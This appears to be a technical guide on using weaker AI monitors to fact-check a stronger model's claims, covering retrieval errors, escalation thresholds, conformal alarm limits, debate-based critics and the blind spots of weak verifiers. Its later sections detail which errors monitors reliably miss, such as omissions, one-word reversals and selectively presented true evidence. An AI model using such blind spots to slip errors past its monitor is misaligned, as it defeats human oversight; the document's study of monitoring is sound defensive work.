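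A verifier that does well with supplied evidence can do much worse when the monitor has to find the evidence itself. Akhtar and colleagues searched for 20 AVeriTeC claims using only the text of each claim and found complete evidence for 6. In an earlier test on the same claims, questions written by a model led to complete evidence for 9, and questions written by human annotators led to it for 16. At the claim-only rate of 6 in 20, a monitor that runs one search for each of its five claims would have complete evidence for one or two. Simple dates and names are probably easier to find than evidence for the disputed public claims in AVeriTeC.

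A wrong verdict can come from a *retrieval error*, in which the right passage never reaches the verifier, or a *judgement error*, in which the verifier has the passage but misuses it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separate the two by tracing the annotators' evidence from the collection to the verdict. They had a 9-billion-parameter model check the same 293 claims twice, first searching small collections that held only evidence selected by annotators, then searching all of Wikipedia or, for AVeriTeC claims, tens of thousands of archived web pages.

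| Claims | Accuracy with small collections | Accuracy with full collections |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, based on Wikipedia | 81% | 62% |
| FEVER 2.0, written to be difficult | 74% | 57% |
| AVeriTeC | 65% | 36% |

With the small collections, nearly all the errors on claims with known evidence were judgement errors. The verifier had all the annotators' evidence in 56 of the 62 cases. Most often, the system withheld a verdict when the evidence was decisive. It did this for 34 claims, and the verifier had complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the verifier itself declined to give a verdict. In the other 18, it gave a firm verdict, but the system's safety rules overturned it.

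More searching would not have fixed some of the system's errors. One rule required an extra review for claims about what someone had said. It looked for reporting words, so it classified "35% of revenue goes to states" as a quotation because of the word "states". In another case, the model correctly reasoned that a claim about Labor Day was false but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule detected the contradiction and changed the verdict to "not enough information". This prevented a false approval but lost the correct refutation, which the system could have recovered from the model's reasoning.

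The full collections caused different problems. For Wikipedia claims with known evidence, the number of correct verdicts hardly changed, but for the 65 claims labelled "not enough information", it fell from 49 to 14. In 48 of the 51 errors on these claims, the system gave a firm verdict. Some of those verdicts may be defensible, if Wikipedia contains a relevant passage that the annotators missed.

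The results with the small collections suggest why. For 39 of the 65 claims, the collections held nothing on the subject, and the system was right about 38. For the other 26, they held sentences about a related claim, and the system was right about only 11. The model could recognise missing evidence when the passages were off the subject, but it often gave a firm verdict when they were related. Qiu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their trained models. A real search nearly always returns something related, so a monitor will mostly face the harder cases.

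On AVeriTeC, retrieval was the more obvious difficulty. Of the 99 claims with cited web pages, only 39 had all those pages in the archive, and the search returned all of them to the verifier for only 6. The system got 42 of the 66 refuted claims right with the small collections, but only 20 when it searched the archive. Part of this drop may be because the small collections contained the annotators' own summaries, which are easier to interpret than web pages.

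Letting the model search again did not clearly recover the lost accuracy in any version tested. These versions looked for missing facts, planned a list of questions or chose their own search tools, using between 2 and 11 model calls per claim. Small differences between versions mean little, because two runs of the basic system on almost identical inputs gave different verdicts on 32 of the 293 claims.

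ClaimCheck's 76.4 percent does not contradict these results, because ClaimCheck used a live search engine and a different set of claims, and its model summarised whole articles before deciding. The gap between 36 and 76 percent shows that a verifier's score depends heavily on its search. A developer should therefore test the monitor with its own search and save the passages retrieved for every verdict. When a verdict is wrong, the developer can then check whether the search missed the decisive passage or whether the verifier or its rules need work.

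### List, match, withhold

The evidence-removal experiments suggest a way to guard against false approval, which is to make the verifier account for every part of the claim:

1. Before reading the evidence, list everything that would have to be shown for the claim to be true, including names, numbers, dates and words such as "heavily" or "only".
2. For each item, copy the words that show or contradict it, and make sure that they concern the same event.
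3. If the evidence contradicts an item, refute the claim. If it shows every item, approve the claim. Otherwise withhold the verdict and record what is missing.

Human evaluators for *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) were similarly asked to copy the text on which they based any verdict except "not enough evidence".

Suppose the monitor searches again for the Norfield layoffs and finds a second article reporting that 140 people lost their jobs when the mill closed in March 2019.

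| What the evidence must show | Undated article on layoffs | Article on the closure |
|---|---|---|
| The employer was the Norfield mill | Yes | Yes |
| It laid off workers while still operating | Yes | No |
| There were 140 of them | No | No, the 140 lost their jobs in the closure |
| It happened in spring 2017 | No | No |

The number 140 belongs to a different event, so two items are still missing. A verifier that only matched words might well approve the claim anyway, because it would find the mill, the layoffs and the number. The second article does not refute the claim either, since the mill could have laid off 140 people in 2017 and another 140 when it closed. The monitor should withhold its verdict. If it can run another search, it can use the missing items to look for the number of layoffs in spring 2017.

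A missing detail should stop a verifier from approving a claim, but not always from refuting it. In the fixed-evidence study by Pavlíček and colleagues, one claim was that tourism makes up 24 percent of Kenya's economic output. The evidence gave figures of 8.2, 10 and 10.9 percent, and three models that read it directly all refuted the claim. The multi-role procedure withheld its verdict because a rule barred it from comparing the claim with figures for a period the claim did not mention. The missing year should not have mattered, because all the figures were far below 24 percent.

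Deciding how literally to read the list is harder. Another claim in that study named two men who had been sentenced to eight months in prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The 9-billion-parameter model approved the claim, as the annotators had, while the 27-billion-parameter model withheld its verdict. The larger model was wrong by the dataset's standard, but a monitor should arguably withhold its verdict too. If a generator had attached the wrong names to the crime, it would have accused two innocent people, and a monitor could not have caught the mistake from this evidence.

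The list should still allow simple inferences. In the study of retrieval and judgement errors, the verifier sometimes withheld a verdict because it did not divide one stated number by another to check a percentage. A percentage should not count as missing if the evidence gives both numbers needed to calculate it.

None of these studies tested the whole procedure. The version that planned a list of questions came close, but it used the list only to guide its searches and never showed it to the verifier. The procedure with several roles required an approved quotation for each verdict. With the 9-billion-parameter model in every role, it gave firm verdicts on 166 of the 300 claims, and 78 percent of these were correct. The same model reading the evidence once gave 203 firm verdicts, of which 75 percent were correct. The stricter procedure made firm verdicts only slightly more reliable, and it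 needed almost four model calls per claim instead of about one. A monitor with little time could reserve it for claims where a false approval would do the most harm, such as a maximum dose.

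## Deciding whether to pass, interrupt or escalate

After judging a claim, the monitor can pass it and let the generator continue, interrupt the generator so that it stops or corrects the claim, or escalate the claim to a stronger, more expensive checker. Passing may let an error through, and interrupting may damage correct text. Escalating takes time and money even when the claim turns out to be correct.

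### The two-threshold rule

Suppose the monitor estimates a probability *p* that the claim is true. The penalty is 10 for a missed error, 4 for a false alarm and 1 for an escalation, and the stronger checker is always right. The expected penalty is then 10 × (1 − *p*) for passing the claim, 4 × *p* for interrupting and 1 for escalating, whatever *p* is.

| Probability that the claim is true | Cost of passing | Cost of interrupting | Cost of escalating | Cheapest choice |
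|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1 | Pass |
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1 | Escalate |
| 0.20 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 1 | Interrupt |

Passing is the best choice when the weak check's score is above 0.90, interrupting is best below 0.25, and escalating is best in between. Kiyani and colleagues prove that a two-threshold rule like this is optimal if the weak check's scores are *calibrated*, meaning that 90 percent of claims scored 0.90 are true, and likewise for every other score.

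The thresholds depend on the penalties. If the penalty for missing an error in a medicine's maximum dose is 100 instead of 10, the monitor should pass the claim only when its probability of being correct is above 0.99. If that penalty stays at 10 but the penalty for escalating is more than about 2.86, the monitor should never escalate. It should pass claims above 0.71 and interrupt for the rest.

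The rule works badly when the monitor is poorly calibrated. If only 70 percent of the claims scored 0.92 are true, passing one leads to an average loss of 3. The monitor passes them anyway, because a score of 0.92 implies an average loss of 0.8, which is less than the loss of 1 from escalating. But calibration alone does not make a monitor useful. In the report with 40 claims and 2 errors, a monitor that scored every claim 0.95 would be perfectly calibrated but would pass both errors. Its scores also need to be *sharp*, which Kiyani and colleagues define as often falling near 0 or 1.

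The weaker model must still choose an action when it withholds a verdict. If a search finds nothing useful, the probability that the claim is wrong stays about the same. An ordinary claim with a 5 percent chance of being wrong would still pass, while a founding year with a 30 percent chance would go to the stronger checker. Escalating the claim about the directors' private agreement probably wouldn't help, since the stronger checker has no evidence either, so that claim stays marked as unverified.

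### Setting the thresholds without calibration

Few small models are well calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also give an online method that adjusts the thresholds as results come in. The developer chooses the share of wrong answers that the system may pass and the share of right answers that it may reject. The system escalates every answer that falls between the thresholds, plus a small random share of those it would otherwise pass or reject. Without these random checks, it could not detect the errors it passes.

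Suppose the system may pass 15 percent of wrong answers, the step size is 0.01, and the system double-checks 10 percent of its confident decisions. When a double-check exposes an error that the system was about to pass, the upper threshold rises by 0.01 × 0.85 ÷ 0.10 = 0.085. Dividing by 0.10 makes up for similar errors that the system didn't double-check. When an ordinary escalation exposes an error, the upper threshold falls by 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0015, because the system is already catching errors at that score. The lower threshold moves similarly when the strong check finds an answer correct.

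The method has a guarantee that requires no assumptions about the scores or the order of the questions, but the guarantee is loose when errors are rare. With the settings above, even after 2,000 wrong answers, it ensures with 95 percent confidence only that the share passed is at most 28 percentage points above the target. A monitor that checked five random claims in each 40-claim report would need about 8,000 reports to encounter that many errors. The guarantee also covers only the average over all claims, so the monitor could do much worse on one kind of claim.

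In experiments on mathematics problems and small Sudoku puzzles, the error rates settled near their 15 percent targets. With stricter targets of 1 percent on Sudoku, the method solved 43.1 percent of the puzzles using 2.87 strong checks per puzzle. Using the strong check on every step solved 44.2 percent with 5.32 strong checks per puzzle, and using only weak checks solved 33.6 percent. The reduction in strong checks was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak scores were less decisive. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) extends the method to several weak verifiers, each with its own thresholds, and adds agreement among the generator's outputs as a second signal.

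### Does escalation catch the right claims?

These experiments used a strong checker that was always right. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested escalation with a strong checker that makes mistakes, GPT-6 Astra, on 495 claims with supplied evidence. The cheap checker was Jev, a commercial model that returns only a verdict and a probability. The combined system kept Jev's verdict when Jev was confident and sent the other claims, roughly a third, to GPT-6 Astra.

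| Checker | Unsupported claims approved | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Jev, escalating when unsure | 19.2% | $2.92 |

The three systems had almost the same accuracy, between 73 and 74 percent with supported and unsupported claims weighted equally. But the combined system approved more unsupported claims than GPT-6 Astra did, which is the difference that matters most for monitoring. It never escalated claims that Jev approved with confidence, so it could not correct the ones Jev got wrong.

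Using Jev's confidence to choose which claims to escalate gave about the same accuracy as escalating a similar share at random. Jev's probability was better at separating supported from unsupported claims than at identifying Jev's own mistakes. The test's 495 claims were too few to reliably detect a small benefit, but a developer should still compare any escalation rule with random escalation of the same share of claims.

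*Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) points out that the value of escalation also depends on which claims the stronger model gets right. Suppose the stronger checker in the worked example approves 14 percent of the false claims it receives, as GPT-6 Astra did. The expected loss from escalating is then 1 + 1.4 × (1 − *p*). The upper threshold falls only from 0.90 to 0.88, but the lower one rises from 0.25 to 0.44. The range worth escalating would shrink further if the stronger checker also rejected some true claims.

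### False alarms add up

If a monitor wrongly flags 2 percent of the supported claims it checks, its chance of raising at least one false alarm on a fully correct 40-claim report is about 55 percent if it checks every claim (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) and about 10 percent if it checks only 5. To keep the chance at 10 percent over 40 checks, it could wrongly flag only about 0.26 percent of supported claims. These figures assume the mistakes are independent. If they cluster, for example because the monitor misreads one source several times, fewer reports will have false alarms.

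Many of the alarms will also be false when errors are rare. Five random checks in the 40-claim report cover only 0.25 errors on average. Even if the monitor catches every error it checks, 28 percent of its alarms will be false at a 2 percent false-alarm rate, and about half will be false at a 5 percent rate.

False alarms also build up when the monitor consults several sources and lets any of them trigger an alarm. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation checkers, compares rules for combining three sources. Flagging every reference missing from at least one source caught 83.5 percent of the bad references but also flagged 72.9 percent of the good ones. Flagging only references missing from all three reduced false alarms to 4.9 percent but caught only 25.1 percent of the bad references. A tool that also looked for contradictions between a reference and the records caught 82.0 percent with 5.1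 percent false alarms, so better evidence helped far more than changing how the sources were combined.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what follows it. In *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), Dip, Zhou and Zhang had a 4-billion-parameter model solve problems, check its own answers and repair those that failed. Checking every answer to 500 mathematics problems turned 2.2 percent of the answers from right to wrong. When a small classifier chose which answers to recheck, the figure was 1.0 percent and overall accuracy was about the same. On questions about everyday knowledge, rechecking everything lowered accuracy from 76.5 to 72.3 percent. The model had no outside evidence, so a monitor with good search results should do less damage, but Ko and colleagues suspected the same kind of over-correction in their system. If an alarm only triggers an escalation, the penalty for a false one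 is 1 instead of 4 in the worked example, so more false alarms are acceptable.

### How CRC Monitor sets its threshold

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) deal with the accumulation of false alarms by limiting them per text instead of per claim. Their system, CRC Monitor, takes a score from a separate verifier at each step and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. They choose the threshold from labelled examples using a statistical method called *conformal risk control* (CRC).

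Suppose a developer wants false alarms in at most 10 percent of correct reports and has 199 reports known to be correct. The monitor scores each report as it would in use, and the developer records the lowest score in each. A report raises a false alarm if its lowest score is below the threshold. The method chooses the highest threshold for which

(reports with a false alarm + 1) ÷ (199 + 1) ≤ 0.10,

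so 19 of the 199 reports may raise one. The added 1 allows for the chance that new reports will be slightly worse than the sample. Because the calculation uses each report's lowest score, it accounts for accumulation without assuming that mistakes are independent. But the threshold suits only the number of checks used to set it. A developer who goes from 5 checks per report to 40 has to set it again.

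This limit holds on average across possible sets of example reports, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too high. A stricter version keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit for all but a small, chosen share of sets, but it catches fewer errors. Both versions require new texts to resemble the examples, which may no longer be true after the generator is updated.

Schirmer and colleagues compared these thresholds with e-valuator, an earlier system based on *sequential testing*. After each step, e-valuator estimates how many times more likely the scores so far are for a wrong text than for a correct one. To limit false alarms to 20 percent of correct texts, its basic version raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 5. If the estimates are right, the limit holds for texts of any length. E-valuator needs a trained estimator for every step, while CRC Monitor needs only one number.

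*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the research by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate results at the 20 percent limit:

| Test | Bad texts caught: CRC Monitor | Bad texts caught: e-valuator | Share of text before the alarm: CRC Monitor | Share of text before the alarm: e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics by Mistral 7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Mathematics by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
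| Single harmful exchanges | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Conversations with people trying to provoke harmful answers | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The simple threshold did about as well as the sequential test in three of the four comparisons and often raised the alarm earlier. It missed many more harmful cases in the long conversations, perhaps because it does not use earlier scores and so cannot add up several weak signs of trouble. However, the basic version of e-valuator exceeded its false-alarm limit on Mistral's solutions when the limit was 5 or 10 percent.

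The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. With false alarms limited to about 30 percent, the method caught over 90 percent of wrong solutions when it used scores from the 7-billion-parameter mathematics verifier, but only around 50 percent when Schirmer and colleagues replaced those scores with Mistral's own word probabilities. The method can also limit missed errors instead, but this raises the false-alarm rate, which was higher for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for the weaker Mistral. None of these tests involved searching for evidence. Their labels applied to whole texts, so the tests don't show whether an alarm pointed to the right claim.

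### Letting a strong critic suggest what to check

A second strong model, the *critic*, could read the text and point the monitor to claims that look wrong. This idea comes from research on *debate*, in which strong models argue in front of a weaker judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one copy of a strong model solved programming and logic problems, and another copy agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its answer with no critic.

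| Strong model → judge | Change in F1 with a critic | Judge did its own checking, no critic | Judge did its own checking, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B → Qwen3.5 35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B → gpt-oss 20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B → Qwen3 4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

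The last two columns cover only correct verdicts. In the three pairings that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. The main effect was that judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference, and the verdicts with and without them agreed in 94 to 99 percent of cases.

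A companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes a critique that corrected a judge's mistake. One problem asked for a tree, or branching diagram, with *n* points and a required total *s*. The solution rejected only totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. On its own, the judge tried the problem's examples and accepted the solution. After the critic named the correct minimum and a case that would fail, the judge worked through *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, found that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the solution.

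In another case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss 20B, wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not have, and then confidently dismissed the objection. Elasky and colleagues describe this as treating the critique as testimony to weigh or summarise instead of a claim to check.

In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, so the experiment can't establish how much of the failure came from the judge neglecting to check. The experiment covered only five pairings, and the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The results are still discouraging for small monitors, since the 4-billion-parameter judge gained nothing.

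*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about science and technology, one true and one false. After the debate, human judges improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent correct. About half of them had started with a false belief about the topic, which helps explain their low initial accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, slightly below chance. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief before the debate, its accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent.

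In this experiment, one debater always had to defend a falsehood, and the judges could not look anything up, whereas a monitor can search for evidence. The experiment therefore measured whether argument alone leads judges to the truth. A less adversarial format may also suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two strong models worked through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3 percent better than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3 percent worse.

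### When a few checks mislead

Checking only a few claims may even make a debate less reliable. Suppose two models argue about whether higher water charges caused the Norfield mill to close, and the monitor can run only one search. The charges didn't cause the closure, but the model arguing that they did mentions that the city doubled them. The monitor confirms this and wrongly takes it as support for the whole argument.

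A check can also count against the honest side. If the other model says the mill's largest customer went bankrupt "without warning", a search may confirm the bankruptcy but not the lack of warning. A checker that answers only yes or no may then reject the statement, and the monitor may distrust the correct explanation because of a detail that doesn't matter. More searches would reduce both risks, and so would asking whether each statement, if true, would settle the question. But *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a judge can confirm the right statement and still be misled by how a debater selects and presents true evidence.

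People who check an AI's answer can make a similar mistake. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 people 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4, and participants knew these answers were usually, but not always, right. They researched each question online for about 20 minutes. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have gained confidence in the conclusion whenever they confirmed any part of the argument.

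Half the participants also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4 and ranked by priority. They scored 73 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without the list. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75 percent. Experts thought only about half the high-priority points were likely to help. Ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers scored 73 percent on average, and two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main study.

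In a separate experiment with 192 people, reading arguments for both answers did not improve overall accuracy, but an exploratory analysis found that it helped when the AI was wrong. According to the published version (2026), the results apply only to these simple methods and are weak evidence about AI oversight in general. A small model may also react differently from a person, although Carro and colleagues' results suggest that it can be just as biased toward a first impression.

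GPT-4's list covered what to look up but not what might be wrong, whereas the useful critiques in Elasky and colleagues' experiment named a specific fault that the judge could test. A monitor could therefore use a critic's objection as a search query and base its verdict only on what the search finds. If the critic's objection is that the mill actually closed because a customer went bankrupt, the monitor searches for the bankruptcy and for reports of why the mill closed. The critic could choose four of the monitor's five claims this way. The monitor should still pick the fifth at random, because a critic may overlook an error or deliberately omit it.

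Elasky and colleagues recommend running two tests on a small set of labelled examples before deployment. The developer measures whether the critic recognises errors better than the judge does alone, then reads the judge's reasoning to see whether the judge actually checks the critic's objections. If either test fails, the developer would probably do better to use the critic's computing time for more searches.

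## Which errors a weaker monitor misses

More searches help only if the monitor can recognise an error once it has the evidence. The monitor misses some kinds of error nearly every time. These *blind spots* exist even when the generator hasn't been trained to get past the monitor.

### Stronger generators make less visible errors

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested how the strength of the generator affects checking. Each of 15 models (GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters) checked answers from all 15. The problems came from 12 benchmarks, with 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 testing college-level knowledge and 901 in reasoning about text. Each generator answered every problem 64 times, and the verifiers judged eight of those answers, half of them wrong where possible. A verifier saw the problem and the whole answer but no reference solution,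 and it reasoned in writing before giving a verdict.

Most verifiers accepted over 70 percent of the right answers, whichever model wrote them, but the share of wrong answers they rejected depended heavily on the generator. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17 percent of those from the much stronger Qwen3 32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so the gap does not simply reflect the stronger model failing on harder problems. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same decline in all three subjects, although the similarity between the two Qwen models, which come from the same developer, may explain part of the drop in this case.

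Weak generators often make surface slips, such as contradicting themselves, and a verifier can reject these without knowing the right answer. Strong generators make fewer slips, but they may overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from there, so everything afterwards agrees with the mistake. Suppose the Norfield paper mill opened in 1962 and closed in 2019, but a report says it opened in 1952. A weak generator might add that the mill ran for 57 years, which contradicts the dates in the report. A strong one would calculate 67 years from the wrong date, and a monitor looking for inconsistencies would find none.

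If a verifier catches a smaller share of a strong generator's errors, this can cancel much of the benefit of using the better generator. Suppose a weak generator gets 30 of 100 problems wrong and a strong one gets 10 wrong. If the verifier rejects 68 percent of the weak generator's wrong answers and 17 percent of the strong one's, the reader receives 9.6 wrong answers from the weak generator and 8.3 from the strong one, even though the strong one made only a third as many errors.

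A better verifier may still miss a strong generator's errors. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as a filter for wrong answers. The gap between them narrowed as the generators became stronger, because both missed more errors. With strong generators, filtering raised the share of right answers by at most about 10 percentage points. Verifiers also tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so they rejected right answers when their own solution was wrong. On hard problems, 39.1 percent of wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

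These models are now old, although the effect of generator strength also appeared in extra tests with reasoning models and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. The verifiers also judged whole answers to problems with a known solution and could not search, whereas a monitor judges single claims from a stream and can often search. The figures therefore apply best to a monitor that relies on its own knowledge. If such a monitor caught 17 percent of the errors it checked, five random checks in the 40-claim report would catch about 2 percent of all errors, compared with 12.5 percent if its verdicts were perfect.

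### Recognising facts from memory

A small model may recognise a fact it could not have produced. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied this *generation-verification gap* by teaching 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, to eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models on ten paraphrases of each fact, then tested whether each model could state the fact, confirm it, and reject a false alternative.

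All the models learned to verify facts before they could state them. When training continued on unrelated facts, the ability to state the old ones collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly. This is encouraging for small monitors, but each model was tested only on facts from its own training, and a small monitor may never have learned the facts that a larger generator uses.

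When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact's answer in the training sentences, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one. The new sentences did not indicate that the old answer was wrong. If a company has changed its chief executive, a monitor that has learned both names may approve a claim that gives the old name, even though it would not have written that claim itself.

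The researchers also tested large commercial models on share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When little had been written about a fact, the models could neither state nor verify it. With more coverage they could verify it but not state it, and with still more they could do both. They could not do both for the lottery numbers from any year. A monitor's memory is therefore least useful for obscure facts, which are probably also the ones a generator most often has to guess.

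A developer could give the monitor a record of what has changed, but gaps in the record can create a new blind spot. Shah, Kakade and Patel tested this with internet technical standards in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026). Four models judged answers that cited a standard after a newer one had replaced it. The models saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, from which they could often infer the replacement. With a correct record, they caught at least 47 of the 48 errors. The researchers then deleted 24 of the replacements from the record, so that it listed those old standards as still in force.

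| Model | Caught from the documents alone | Caught with the incomplete record | Caught with the same record and a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 | 5 |

With the record, the models missed errors that they had caught without it. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" did not fix this. Warning the models about gaps in the record led the three commercial models to catch the errors again, but it also brought back their false alarms about standards that a newer document had only amended. The warning helped the small open model, Gemma, much less. A developer who chooses a small monitor cannot assume that telling it about gaps in its sources will be enough.

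### Which planted errors reviewers miss

Researchers test which kinds of error go unnoticed by planting errors in scientific papers and counting how many an AI reviewer reports. These reviewers have an easier job than a live monitor because they read the finished paper, and many of them are also large models. A small monitor is therefore likely to miss the errors they miss.

AI systems have quickly become better at finding errors in research papers. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which introduced a test called SPOT, the best model found 21.1 percent of 91 real errors in published papers. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, report that the best system, which used GPT-5.5, found 71.6 percent of planted errors. When each of four cheaper models replaced GPT-5.5, the system found between 33 and 56 percent.

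Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so some of the improvement since SPOT may not be genuine. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested one reviewing system on both kinds. The system found over 70 percent of the contradictions planted in papers' main claims. In papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error, it raised a concern similar to that error in only 26 percent of cases and identified the exact error in 16 percent. However, the withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and physics, and the system was designed for machine-learning papers.

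Omissions are the clearest example of errors a weaker monitor misses. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers, partly by deleting text. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that some might be unreported.

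A claim-by-claim monitor is even less suited to finding omissions, because it can only extract claims that are in the text. If a report says that a drug halved the risk of stroke but leaves out that the trial enrolled only patients over 70, every claim the monitor extracts may be true.

**Reversed trends** appear in the text as claims that reviewers can check, but reviewers still miss them. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers and kept the evidence that contradicted them. Two older models, with 72 and 124 billion parameters, caught 12.1 percent. Neither caught any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy "degrades" when the tables show it improving. A reversal can change just one word, so most of the sentence still matches the evidence. An instruction to cross-check the paper's statements raised the share of all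 errors caught to 22.2 percent.

The two models also had different weaknesses. Given only the text, the larger model caught 36 percent of the altered numbers and the smaller one caught 1 percent. Adding the papers' figures lowered the overall detection rate.

A small model trained to check papers can catch more errors than a much larger model without that training. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to investigate papers, which caught 27 percent of the errors planted in 115 papers. Three systems built on a 397-billion-parameter model that wasn't trained for the task caught 15 to 21 percent. The small reviewer mostly missed inconsistent numbers and reversals of cause and effect. It also recorded some errors in its working notes but left them out of the final review, so a monitor's developer should check that every problem in the notes leads to an alarm or an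 explanation.

**Local errors in formulas**, such as a changed sign or subscript, are harder for reviewers to catch than false statements in prose. The best system of Nguyen and colleagues caught 83 percent of the false claims and 85 percent of the flaws in experimental design, but only 47 percent of the local errors. A language model is a poor tool for this check when a program can repeat the calculation. *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a paper-writing system that recalculates every number from the raw results. Two people audited two of its papers by hand and found no wrong numbers among the 260 they checked.

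Overstated claims also remained in the same papers. One paper opened with the claim that mislabelled data lowers the accuracy of "linear classifiers", although the study had tested only one kind, logistic regression. The system's auditor had matched the sentence to a supported claim about logistic regression and accepted the broader wording. It flagged the sentence when it read the finished paper without the list of supported claims. A monitor can make the same mistake by approving a broad claim when it has found evidence only for a narrower one.

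In each of three trials, that auditor had caught all six overstated claims that the researchers planted. It had caught only three of the five overstatements that people had found across five papers, including three written by another system, which is another reason not to rely on planted errors alone. Nguyen and Bagci then wrote new rules telling the auditor to list what a study had not tested before judging the sentences, and it caught four of the five. They wrote the rules after seeing those five sentences, so the result is only a first indication.

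**Contradictions between passages** are harder to find the farther they are from a paper's main claims. Teo and colleagues mapped each of 257 papers as a network of claims, evidence and methods, and planted 1,164 contradictions at different distances from a main claim. Every reviewing system caught fewer as the number of links to the main claim grew. This distance measures how closely an error bears on the main claim, not how many pages separate the two passages. A detail far from the main claim, such as a machine setting, can still matter to a reader.

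A monitor may also miss errors that it can find only by comparing distant passages, because it may no longer have the earlier passage in view. The system that Nguyen and colleagues found best keeps a running summary of definitions and claims, and compares each new passage with it. With GPT-5.5, this system caught 83 percent of false claims, compared with 67 percent when the model read the whole paper at once. For errors in formulas that a reader can find without the rest of the paper, the rate rose only from 46 to 47 percent. The system also examines each passage separately, so the summary may not explain the whole improvement. A live monitor could keep a similar summary as the stronger model writes.

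### Why repeated checks leave blind spots

Checking again can catch errors that a monitor misses only some of the time, but not those it misses every time because of a blind spot.

Suppose a monitor always accepts 30 percent of the unsupported claims it checks. It accepts each of the others one time in five, independently on every check. The share that survives *k* checks is

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20^*k*.

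The first check misses 44 percent of errors. A developer who knew only this average and assumed that each check misses errors at random would expect all three checks to miss 0.44³, or 8.5 percent, of them.

| Checks per claim | Expected misses if all misses were chance | Actual misses | Share of the misses due to the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% | 68% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 32.8% | 91% |
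| 3 | 8.5% | 30.6% | 98% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 30.0% | Nearly 100% |

Three checks still miss about 31 percent of errors, and no number of checks can bring the figure below 30 percent. As the last column shows, the first check removes most of the errors the monitor can recognise, so later checks go mainly to errors it can't recognise.

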